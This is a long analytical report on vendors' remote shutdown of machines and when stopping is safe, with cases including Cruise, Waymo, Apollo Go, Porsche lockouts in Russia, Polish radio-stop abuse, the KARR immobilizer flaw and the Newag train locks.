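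The critics are right about limits that a vendor imposes on itself. Such limits give substantial protection against typing errors, software bugs and thieves with a single stolen password, but not against the vendor's own management, a government that can give it orders, or an intruder who controls its updates. A buyer who worries about any of those has to ask who besides the vendor must take part in shutting down the fleet, and whether that party could refuse.

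## Whether a stopped machine is a safe machine

The case for remote shutdown assumes that a stopped machine does less harm than a running one. That is nearly always true of a stamping press, but not of a drone above a street, which falls if it loses power. A vendor has to know how the machine will stop, where it will come to rest, and who depends on it before calling the stop command a safety function.

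### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the motor maker JVL reproduces in a manual.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | A saw blade coasts until friction or a brake stops it |
| 1 | The motors use their power to bring the machine to rest, then lose it | A drive brakes a heavy grinding wheel, then switches off |
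| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest and keep their power | A robot arm pauses and holds its load in the air |

Cutting the power at once may not be the quickest way to stop a machine. A heavy wheel can keep spinning long after its motor loses power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the machine's zone until it has coasted down. A controlled stop is often faster, but it works only if the drive works. The sensor maker wenglor says in *Stop Category* that designers may use categories 0 and 1 for an emergency shutdown, but not category 2. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so a fault could start it again.

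According to Schneider Electric, the stop category for each machine is chosen through a risk assessment. The categories describe only what happens to the motors. They don't cover the effects of a stop outside the machine, such as a hospital losing electricity or a truck approaching a stopped vehicle from behind.

### The minimal risk condition

When a self-driving car can't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible. The term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. J3016 also states that it is not a safety standard.

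The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has campaigned for years to add a minimum requirement to the definition of "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of J3016 instead of level 4. A level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith regrets that the term may soon become "mitigated risk condition". The new name would be more accurate, though, because a car stopped in traffic may have reduced one risk by creating another.

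### Six machines, six different stops

A vendor can evaluate its stop command by asking what kind of stop lowers the danger, who remains at risk, and how long the machine stays safe after it stops.

| System | Stop that lowers the danger | Who may still be at risk | How long the stop stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamping press | Power cut at once or after braking, with a block under the ram | A worker already caught, who needs the ram to rise | As long as the block holds |
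| Parked car | Start inhibit | Anyone who needs the car to escape a wildfire | Until somebody has to leave |
| Car on a highway | Gradual loss of engine power, with steering, brakes and lights working, until the car is off the road | People in the car and in those behind it | Seconds in a lane, longer on the shoulder |
| Train in a tunnel | Braking to a halt, if nothing is burning | Passengers, as heat or smoke builds up | Perhaps an hour or two, but no time at all in a fire |
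| Drone in flight | Landing, followed by a power cut | People underneath | While hovering, as long as the battery lasts |
| Home battery running a ventilator | Disconnection after another supply has taken over | The patient | As long as the ventilator's own battery lasts |

When a car stops on a highway, the danger comes from other drivers. At 110 kilometers an hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 110 meters to stop. If a truck hides the stationary car and then swerves around it, the driver behind the truck has much less distance than that.

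Railways come closest to treating a stop as always safe, because the signals keep the next train out of an occupied stretch of track. In 2023, people in Poland exploited this assumption by broadcasting a false stop signal. A fire in a tunnel is the exception, since passengers on a stopped train would have to walk out through the smoke. Some trains therefore let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake until the train has left the tunnel.

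Cutting power to a drone in flight is itself dangerous. A quadcopter that loses power 100 meters up hits the ground about four and a half seconds later, at up to 160 kilometers an hour. Hovering avoids the fall but drains the battery, so the drone still has to land.

Disconnecting a home battery can protect an electrician, but it can also kill a patient whose medical equipment depends on it. It may not remove the fire risk either, because a disconnected battery still holds its charge and a damaged cell can ignite on its own. A vendor that disconnects batteries over a defect needs evidence that charging or discharging causes the fires.

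A start inhibit avoids several of these hazards. It can't make a flying drone fall or strand a moving car in the fast lane. Ford's Start Inhibit and General Motors' Remote Ignition Block both work this way. The General Motors system prevents an engine from restarting after the driver turns it off, according to GM Canada's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance*.

A start inhibit blocks the next start instead of stopping a running engine, so the driver chooses where the car will stand without knowing that the stop is final. The car could be stranded on a ferry deck or on a mountain road in January. If the engine stalls on a railroad crossing, a start inhibit keeps the car there. On a machine that runs all the time, such as a home battery, a start inhibit has no effect until a fault or an update makes the machine restart, perhaps months later and during a power cut.

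### OnStar's slowdown of stolen cars

Police sometimes want to stop a stolen car while it is moving, because a chase endangers everyone nearby. General Motors designed a remote command for this, called Stolen Vehicle Slowdown, and planned to introduce it on about 20 models for 2009 through its in-car service OnStar.

The owner reports the theft to the police and then calls OnStar, which checks that the owner hasn't opted out of the feature and locates the car by satellite. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the police can request a slowdown only once they have a clear line of sight to the car. An OnStar adviser then makes the car's exterior lights flash so the officers can see that OnStar has the right one. According to Pursuit Response, a website about police pursuits, the adviser sends a signal that gradually reduces engine power when the officers judge that conditions are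 suitable. After the arrest, OnStar can restore the power if the police ask, so somebody can drive the car away.

When OnStar remotely stops a stolen car, the thief can still pull over. "The steering works. The brakes work," an OnStar executive said in a news report quoted in *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely* (Schneier, 2007). Schneier was "not sure this is a good idea". Simply cutting the power in the middle of a bend would make pulling over much harder.

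In this design, an officer who can see what is around the machine chooses when to slow it, which answers the objection that a remote technician can't see its surroundings. GM counted nearly 250 slowdowns in the first five years, about one a week, according to *OnStar Celebrates Five Years of Stolen Vehicle Slowdowns* (2013). The police evidently found the system useful, though the count can't show how many crashes the slowdowns prevented.

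The safeguards work only when cars are disabled one at a time, because nobody could put a police officer behind every car in a fleet. The confirmations also appear to be steps that OnStar's staff follow rather than conditions the car checks, so an intruder who could send the slowdown signal to a million cars would not need to wait for a clear stretch of road.

### The Cruise car that stopped and then moved

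On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, struck her at almost 19 miles an hour and stopped within two seconds with her underneath it.

About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's software was supposed to choose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic after each collision. It had misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

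Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped again only because one of its wheels was slipping against the woman's body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

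A car at the curb is safer for the traffic behind it than one in a lane, but any movement was dangerous for the woman. Even a stationary car was tolerable for her only until help arrived, because it had stopped with a tire on at least one of her legs. When rescuers reached the scene eight minutes after the crash, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still until they could free her.

Cruise updated the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. Koopman goes further and recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision, even if it blocks the road. He suspects Cruise had favored quick pullovers because people had criticized it when its cars got stuck and blocked traffic.

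The crash also led to a fleet-wide stop, but it came late. The faulty software was in all 950 of Cruise's driverless systems. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the company did not point it out when it briefed the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), according to a Quinn Emanuel law firm investigation published by Cruise (2024). The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on October 24, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. Koopman argues that it should have done so right after the crash. Cruise could have brought the cars back to their depots, where they would have been in nobody's way, so the three-week delay made nobody on the road safer.

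### The Waymo cars that stayed where they were

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the city, had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

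Waymo (2026) explained the cause in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and usually drive on, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed down. Waymo had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

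A small overload can produce long waits. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 24 come in. The backlog grows by four a minute, so after 55 minutes 220 cars are waiting and the newest faces an 11-minute delay. Every car relied on the same remote staff, and the power cut made hundreds of cars need them at once. This common-cause failure produced false stops across the area, even though nobody had sent a stop command.

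Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. It says some of them came from ordinary congestion and over 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. In the others, at least 63 in all, people had to retrieve the car by hand, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. The authority's account of a city hearing describes the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right, because a single car could stop several times.

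The stops obstructed emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a Waymo car was in its way, and another Waymo car that blocked a fire engine headed to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

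Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the power cut. But firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, which prevents new trips but doesn't clear cars already stopped in the street.

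Waymo has since added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark traffic lights surge. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The company said in its first account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It described more training for hotline staff at the city hearing, as well as a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car.

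Those changes should help in the next power cut. They would help less if an earthquake took down the mobile network, because a car that still needed an answer could not get one. Smith raised this possibility soon after the event. He also noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff would have had to free them in the right order.

The San Francisco power cut also complicates Koopman's advice to wait for remote assistance. The advice is good after a crash, because crashes happen one at a time and moving the car could injure somebody underneath it, but it fails when one event leaves hundreds of cars waiting at once. A car that has hit nobody and simply cannot interpret a traffic light should be able to do something safe on its own if no answer comes within, say, half a minute.

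### Later stoppages in 2026

A similar failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026. At least 100 driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads, a traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. Some passengers were stranded on expressways, and there were minor collisions, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

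The cause is less certain than in San Francisco. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. That would fit a passenger's report that customer service had mentioned a network fault. But Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

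The consequences for passengers depended on where their car had stopped. The passenger who mentioned the network fault pressed a button, opened the door and walked away. Others spent almost two hours on an elevated road until the police got them out, according to the 凤凰网 commentary. All of these cars had reached what their designers define as the condition of least risk.

China stopped issuing new permits for driverless taxis after the failure (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*) and resumed in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. A Chinese safety standard then awaiting approval would require a car to use its onboard systems to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance. This requirement addresses the weakness seen in San Francisco more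 directly than a faster hotline does.

On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). For hours, more than 30 stuck cars blocked the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Guidance from a remote employee can't move a car with an empty battery.

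California's action against Waymo in November shows how to restrict a fleet without stranding anyone. After Waymo cars drove into construction zones, the DMV called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned the company from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). A ban like this can take effect when the company plans the next trip, so no car has to stop in a freeway lane.

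### When stopping is a valid safety action

These cases suggest a test. Let *c* be the expected harm done while the machine comes to a halt, *s* the harm per hour while it stands still, *r* the harm per hour if it had kept running, and *T* the hours until somebody restarts it, removes it or replaces what it was supplying. Stopping reduces the total harm only if

*c* + *s* × *T* < *r* × *T*.

For a press with a cracked brake, *c* and *s* are close to zero, so almost any danger justifies a stop. For a drone over a crowd, *c* alone can outweigh everything else. For an external battery that powers a ventilator, *s* stays low until the ventilator's internal battery runs out, then becomes very high.

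A fleet-wide stop raises both *s* and *T*. One taxi stopped in an intersection is a nuisance, but a hundred stopped taxis block each other, ambulances, and the crews sent to retrieve them. Results from stopping single cars therefore don't show that stopping a whole fleet is safe.

Adding up the harm can also hide who bears it. The Cruise car helped traffic by pulling over, but doing so injured the woman underneath it. A vendor should apply the test separately to each affected group, including people who never bought the machine.

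If simply stopping a machine would be unsafe, the remote command has to specify a safe state and leave the machine enough power and control to reach it. A car should leave the road before it stops, and a drone should land. Both have to be able to do this without a connection, because the event that makes the stop necessary may also have cut it. A taxi fleet can finish its trips and return to its depots. A home battery has no safe state of its own while a patient depends on it, so the vendor has to arrange another power supply before disconnecting it. Until then, the vendor should be able to send only a warning.

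## What outages and false commands have shown

Machines can stop for no good reason even when the vendor has chosen a good safe state, and each cause needs a different repair. Deye's inverters stopped because an authorization check failed, and cars and trains have stopped because of a lost connection or an imitated signal. Researchers have also found immobilizers that strangers could trigger with a guessable password or a shared key.

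### Porsches that would not start

*Porsche outage in Russia serves as a reminder of the risks* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Rolf, Russia's largest car dealership group, noticed a surge in service requests from Porsche owners on November 28, 2025. Some cars would not start, and others stalled seconds after starting. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* reports failures in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities. Rolf said the cars had lost contact with their factory-installed alarm units, which communicate by satellite, and that any Porsche could lock itself, whatever its model or engine.

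The alarm unit is part of Porsche's Vehicle Tracking System, which dates from 2013. CarExpert (2025) reports that the system shuts the car down if it loses its satellite signal, which would make it a kind of expiring permission. The unit presumably tolerates short gaps in the signal, such as a night in an underground garage, but this gap lasted too long.

Porsche told a German car magazine that its parent company, Porsche AG, was not responsible because the Russian cars had a country-specific version of the system. heise's *Porsche in Russia* reports that Porsche also said other markets were unaffected. The company had stopped deliveries to Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but still owned subsidiaries there. Its Russian importer reportedly acknowledged the problem without offering a solution.

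The suggestion of sabotage came from a Rolf representative, who told the news site RBC, "It's possible this was done deliberately." The Moscow Times found no evidence for that. MotorBiscuit relayed another guess, that someone was jamming satellite signals. Failures in several distant cities within days suggest a problem in something the cars shared, such as a server or a service contract, but widespread jamming or a deliberate shutdown could also explain them. In December 2025 heise described the cause as unknown, and nobody appears to have published one since.

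The design was poor whichever explanation is right. An owner in St. Petersburg stopped for a takeaway meal, found his car wouldn't start, and spent two days trying to work out why. A dashboard warning and a few weeks' grace would have given him time to see a mechanic. If the connection never came back, he would also have needed a way to start the car without it, such as the single-use code that Ford provides with Start Inhibit, which a thief wouldn't have.

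Losing contact doesn't have to stop a car. According to heise, Mercedes-Benz owners in Russia had similar trouble, though much less often, and could still drive.

Mechanics and some owners restarted Porsches by resetting or disabling the alarm unit, although some of the cars later failed again. A professional thief could presumably do the same, so the system that stranded hundreds of owners offered limited protection against theft.

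### Poland's open stop signal

Trains in Poland carry a radio receiver that applies the emergency brakes when it picks up a signal called radio-stop. The signal works on any train within range, which can be several kilometers. In August 2023, unauthorized people used the signal to stop trains in several parts of the country.

Whoever sent the false commands didn't have to break into anything, because the signal is unencrypted, the receiver doesn't authenticate the sender, and the instructions are public. The Polish security site Niebezpiecznik pointed this out to readers who were calling the events a cyberattack (Notes from Poland (2023)).

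The radio-stop signal is open to anyone with a radio, including outsiders, because any railway worker with a radio has to be able to stop any train. A worker who sees a truck stuck on a crossing has seconds to act and may not know which train is coming or which company runs it. If the signal required a key, an expired key or an incompatible radio could cause a missed stop, which might kill hundreds of people, whereas a false stop usually delays trains by a few minutes.

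Yaniv Mallet of Cylus, a company that sells railway security, similarly says in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* that designers of older railway systems concentrated on making them fail safely and did not see a stopped train as a concern. The specification was public so that different companies' equipment could work together. According to Radio Kraków, Ireneusz Merchel, then head of the track operator PKP PLK, said the system had prevented many dangerous events, but he gave no number.

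The disruption began on the night of August 25 in the northwest, where about 20 trains stopped. Between the stop signals, railway radios played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Two days later, police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, in the northeastern city of Białystok. Prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that morning. Reuters reported that 25 more trains stopped in four regions on August 29.

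Delays to passenger trains ranged from under a minute to somewhere between ten and twenty minutes, according to Merchel. The harm stayed small partly because stopped trains could be released quickly. The dispatcher and driver spoke as soon as a train stopped, and if the signal was false, the train moved off within minutes (Radio Kraków).

The signal can't derail a train, change its route or turn a red light green. Two derailments and a collision happened on the Thursday before the disruption, but the operator investigated them separately. PKP PLK said passengers had not been in danger.

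Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) sees more danger. In April 2025 it caught a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. In its announcement, *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, the agency says he risked a large-scale transport disaster, but doesn't explain how. The operator's argument about collisions is stronger, since the signals protect a stationary train. But passengers are hard to evacuate from a bridge if something else goes wrong, and sudden braking can throw people who are standing.

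A deputy interior minister saw the 2023 signals as an attempt to destabilize the country before the October election, while Niebezpiecznik called them pranks. Andrzej Bartosiewicz, who heads an association of Polish security officers, said that the operator recorded several hundred cases of misuse every year and that the latest ones did not exceed the usual number. Both views of the motive could be partly right, because anybody can send the signal, including pranksters and foreign intelligence services.

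### Replacing the signal

Merchel promised in 2023 to speed up the replacement of the old radios, which he expected to cost about 200 million złoty, with train companies paying most of it. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the Polish infrastructure ministry, told parliament in January 2025 that the old radios could not be switched off completely until GSM-R, a digital radio system for railways, was in place. The GSM-R contract covers about 13,800 kilometers of line, of which about 1,600 had the equipment installed by then. The ministry could not give a completion date because the operator and its contractor were in mediation over the schedule.

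The first lines began using GSM-R in December 2025. With the sections added in March 2026, it was due to cover about 1,500 kilometers, according to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026). That is roughly 11 percent of the planned network. Developing Telecoms reported that tests on the Central Railway Line, one of the country's most important routes, were scheduled for August 2026.

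As a stopgap, the operator bought 500 radio sets that can use a modified stop signal that is harder to imitate. It planned to start studying such a signal in 2025, and the train companies would have to accept it. A partial changeover is difficult because the old signal has to keep working as long as any train depends on it. Switching it off early would end the false stops but leave some trains with no emergency signal.

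GSM-R has its own weakness. Piotr Combik, a transport specialist in Bartosiewicz's association, warned in 2023 that trains brake when they lose the connection, and that one control point serves far more trains than a radio-stop signal can reach.

The problem occurred in Germany, which already relies on GSM-R, late in the evening of June 23, 2026. Every train in the country stopped, and service resumed gradually about two hours later (ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains* (2026)). The network carries an average of 50,000 trains a day.

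The railway's radio system failed after technicians replaced a network switch as planned and this set off a software error, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ausfall des Funksystems*. A twin system and a second fallback over the public mobile network were both working, but the error produced no fault message, so the automatic changeover did not start. Staff had to rule out a cyberattack before switching over by hand.

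The mechanism for switching between the main system and its two backups failed, and it was a single point of failure. Multiplying the failure rates of the three systems would not have accounted for this risk. The railway has since restricted maintenance to the hours between midnight and 4 a.m., and to whichever system is not in use.

Poland is replacing a signal that causes frequent small disruptions with a system that could cause a rare but very large one. That may be the right choice, because anyone can abuse the old signal. But the operator would be wise to rehearse switching to its backup systems before most of the network depends on them.

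### Immobilizers with guessable passwords

Many drivers add an immobilizer after buying a car, often combined with a satellite tracker. The owner can then use an app to locate the car and shut off the engine. In 2019 security researchers reported that two such products came with guessable default passwords.

An attacker could disable many cars as well as steal one. If a vendor gives its customers the same default password, or a predictable one, and many never change it, a short program can try the defaults on every account. The attacker can then disable cars across the fleet, even if the vendor only designed a command to disable one car at a time.

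Beau Woods of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in *Remote kill switches meant to secure cars could create new risks* that attackers could shut down roads by immobilizing large numbers of cars, and that stopping millions at once could cut off deliveries of food and fuel. He cites Georgia Tech research suggesting that an attacker might target every vehicle in a chosen area.

Woods describes a possible attack, not one that took place, and doesn't say how many cars were at risk. Two products are also a small sample. He says researchers had examined only a few trackers, but that most on the market shared the same design. If so, the two vendors were probably not unusual.

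A simple fix is for the vendor to refuse to activate the immobilizer until the owner has chosen a new password. If commands pass through the vendor's server, the vendor could also cap how many cars can be stopped in an hour, which would limit the damage from passwords that remain weak.

### One key for 2.2 million cars

The July 2026 findings concern the KARR security system, which car dealers, mainly in Southern California, install under the dashboard to track their stock and prevent theft. Dealers then offer it to the buyer as a paid extra. If the buyer declines, the device stays in the car and remains active. About half the people who have one don't know it, according to Aaron Schulman, the computer scientist who led the research (KPBS's *UCSD researchers discover flaw in KARR anti-theft system* (2026)).

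His team at the University of California San Diego came across it by accident. In 2018 they were searching for card skimmers, which criminals hide in gas pumps to copy payment cards, and kept picking up Bluetooth signals they couldn't identify. They traced the signals to security devices in cars. To find out how the devices check which phones may control them, they took apart the company's app. They found that every KARR device used the same key, so they could write their own app that worked on all of them.

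The study identified at least 1.4 million vulnerable vehicles, and the team later raised its estimate to at least 2.2 million, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026). Most came from Honda, Toyota, Mazda, Ford and Jeep dealerships. Through resale, several hundred thousand have ended up in other parts of the United States, in Canada and as far away as Japan.

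An attacker within about five yards could lock or unlock the doors, sound the horn, flash the headlights and keep the car from starting. KPBS says the company's app lets owners "shut off the engine" of a stolen car, but the university says the device can't shut off an engine that is already running. A thief may find it more useful to unlock the doors and then start the car with locksmiths' tools.

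Because of the short range, an attacker has to walk up to each car, so nobody could stop 2.2 million of them in an evening. If the cars had used the same key over a mobile connection, an attacker on another continent could have tried it.

*Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined six systems and found three of them robust. The other two with critical flaws were CarLink and Rockledge. To attack a Rockledge device, somebody would have to be nearby when the driver used it, record the exchange and play it back later. A command counter is meant to stop this kind of attack. The researchers could not confirm the finding with Rockledge, which had not responded to them when the university published its account.

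The researchers told KARR about the flaw on January 21, 2025. The company met them soon afterward and took some first steps, but did not release corrected software until July 20, 2026, almost 18 months later. It called the flaw "highly complex" and said it presented "a low risk to customers under real-world conditions". KARR also said it had not seen anybody use the flaw to break into or steal a car (DeGeurin, 2026, *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors*).

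That reply is only partly convincing. Finding the key took skill, but whoever found it could put it into an app that anyone could use, which is why the researchers have withheld the details. The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence, because a car unlocked by Bluetooth looks the same afterward as one whose owner forgot to lock it.

Many of the cars may never get the fix. Owners have to download the KARR app and install the new software themselves, and those who don't know about the device have no reason to. If only the half who know about it install the update, about 1.1 million cars will remain vulnerable. Removing the device means opening the dashboard and cutting wires connected to the ignition. An automatic update would have fixed the cars faster, but it would have carried the risks of any remote update channel.

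The researchers recommend letting a new phone connect only after somebody presses a button inside the car. That would stop a stranger on the sidewalk from connecting, even with the key. It would also leave the owner in control and work without an internet connection.

### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Units affected | Time to recover | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
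| Porsches in Russia, 2025 | Tracking units lost contact; cause unknown | Hundreds of cars | Days for some owners; some cars failed again | A grace period, and a code that works offline |
| Polish radio-stop, August 2023 | People imitated an open stop signal | About 20 trains on the first night, 25 on August 29 | Minutes for most trains, hours for the first region | A signal that is hard to imitate |
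| German railway radio, June 2026 | Planned work caused a software error | Every train in the country | About two hours | A rehearsed changeover to the backup |
| Immobilizers, 2019 | Researchers found guessable default passwords | No attack reported | Not applicable | A new password before activation, and a cap on stops per hour |
| KARR devices, 2026 | Researchers found one key shared by all devices | At least 2.2 million cars exposed; no known attack | Almost 18 months until a correction, longer for owners who don't install it | A separate key for each device, and a button press to add a phone |

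A cap on stops per hour would not have helped in the three cases where machines stopped. The Porsches and the German trains stopped because a connection failed, and the Polish signal went straight from a radio to the trains. A designer who thinks only about misuse of the stop command will miss these other ways machines can be stopped.

### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

The number of such events doesn't show whether remote shutdown is dangerous or safe, because the total number of stop orders is unknown. Suppose newspapers report ten false stops by each of two vendors. If the first has sent 1,000 stop orders and the second 100,000, their rates of false stops are 1 percent and 0.01 percent. Stops that work as intended seldom make the news, so readers can't tell which vendor has the higher rate.

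The count of failures is unreliable too. Reporters from several countries covered the failure of hundreds of Porsches at once, but when a faulty immobilizer keeps a single car from starting, the car goes to a mechanic, who may blame the battery. Cases where the system fails to stop a stolen car are even harder to count, because a theft in which the thief blocked the shutdown signal looks like any other car theft.

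Vendors could supply some of the missing numbers. General Motors has published a count of its stolen-car slowdowns, but not how many were mistakes or how many attempts failed. Poland's railway operator monitors misuse of the stop signal and reports every case to the police, the telecommunications regulator and the railway guards, but it does not publish how often workers used the signal to stop a train in real danger. With that figure, outsiders could compare the several hundred false stops a year with the accidents the signal may have prevented.

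## Who decides where and when a machine may run

Better passwords and separate keys would have prevented some of these failures by keeping outsiders from sending the stop command. They can't keep a vendor from using the command against its own customer. Suppose the maker of a stamping press secures its stop command so that nobody else can send it, then stops the press because the factory hired a cheaper mechanic. A security audit would find no fault, because the signature is genuine and the right machine stopped, but the factory would still object that the vendor had no right to make the decision.

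In any such dispute, it helps to ask who set the rule, who knew about it, who could appeal, and who was harmed if the decision was wrong. In a long-running case about Polish trains, nobody has admitted to setting the rule.

### The trains that would not start

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in southwestern Poland. Four years later the trains needed a major inspection. Newag bid for the work, but the railway chose an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), on price alone, according to Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?*.

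SPS had 60 working days to service each train. In April 2022, seven months after it signed the contract, trains it had serviced would not start, and both SPS and the railway asked Newag for a quote to get one running. RAILTARGET, a railway news site, reports that the railway had to cut its timetable and that SPS faced penalties for every day of delay.

SPS also hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They got the trains running after about two months of analysis, according to *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, a summary by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

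The researchers copied the software from the trains' controllers. According to Gizmodo's *How a Group of Train Hackers Exposed a Right to Repair Nightmare*, they used an algorithm to compare the code of working trains with that of locked ones. A difference alone proves little, because two working trains may run different versions of the software. But the researchers also decompiled the program, turning machine code back into something a person can read, and looked for the conditions that locked the trains.

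The researchers then tested this explanation on locked trains. The controllers store the program in one kind of memory and saved settings in another. The researchers changed particular settings without changing the program, and the trains started. This is the best evidence in the case, because changing a setting would not have fixed a train with a broken part.

The conditions differed from train to train. Together, RAILTARGET and Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, an article written for the Polish news site OKO.press, describe five:

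- the train had spent more than ten days at the coordinates of certain repair shops;
- it had stood still for 21 days;
- somebody had replaced a component without authorization;
- it had covered a million kilometers;
- the date fell within a set period.

The date lock in train 31WE-015 disables the train on November 21 and again on December 21, each time until the first of the following month. An independent workshop had scheduled the train's maintenance for November 2021. The researchers left the lock in place because removing it would have meant changing the program, and the train would then have needed a new certificate before it could carry passengers.

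None of these locks needed a network connection. Dragon Sector said in a statement published by Railway Technology that nobody can update the Impuls software over a mobile network or the internet. The location rule was therefore a stored geofence that nobody could change remotely, so it is a borderline case of remote shutdown. Whoever entered the coordinates still decided, perhaps years in advance, where the owner could have its trains repaired. Disconnecting the trains from the internet protects against a hostile command, but these locks would still have worked.

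### Newag's denial

Newag says in the white paper that it never introduced anything designed to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5 percent of its business and breakdowns harm the reliability record it relies on to sell new trains. This is a fair point about the company as a whole, but a lock could still have benefited Newag in a single dispute. According to Newag's own chronology, the railway ordered diagnostic work from it on five of the 11 trains in 2022.

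Newag has given different explanations of where the code might have come from. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors had tampered with the software. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and passed on a theory that the researchers' changes had made the trains "go crazy". But Newag states in its lawsuit against the researchers that they installed no modified software. The theory also gets the order of events wrong, since SPS hired the researchers because trains already wouldn't start.

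A warning on the driver's display is harder for Newag to explain. The white paper argues that the researchers knew they were infringing copyright because the train displayed a message saying so. Woźniak found that the message apparently appeared when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days. Standing still that long is one of the conditions for a lock. The display and the controllers run separate software, so somebody had put the same 21-day limit into both, and used it in the display to detect that a lock had been bypassed. When Woźniak asked about the conditions for the warning, Newag's spokesman replied that the company didn't know them "as we are not the authors".

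The locks almost certainly existed. CSIRT NASK, one of Poland's national cybersecurity response teams, judged the researchers' reports credible, according to the digital affairs ministry's reply to a question in parliament (Olszewski, 2025). The evidence about who installed the locks is circumstantial. It suggests that somebody with access to Newag's software installed them, but it doesn't identify a person or prove that management knew.

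### The inquiries and the lawsuit

SPS complained to the Polish competition office in July 2022. According to Newag, the office declined to open a case that year, calling the matter a civil dispute that arose because the railway had not secured access to the control system. CSIRT NASK took the reports to the anti-corruption bureau in December 2022 and to the Internal Security Agency a month later.

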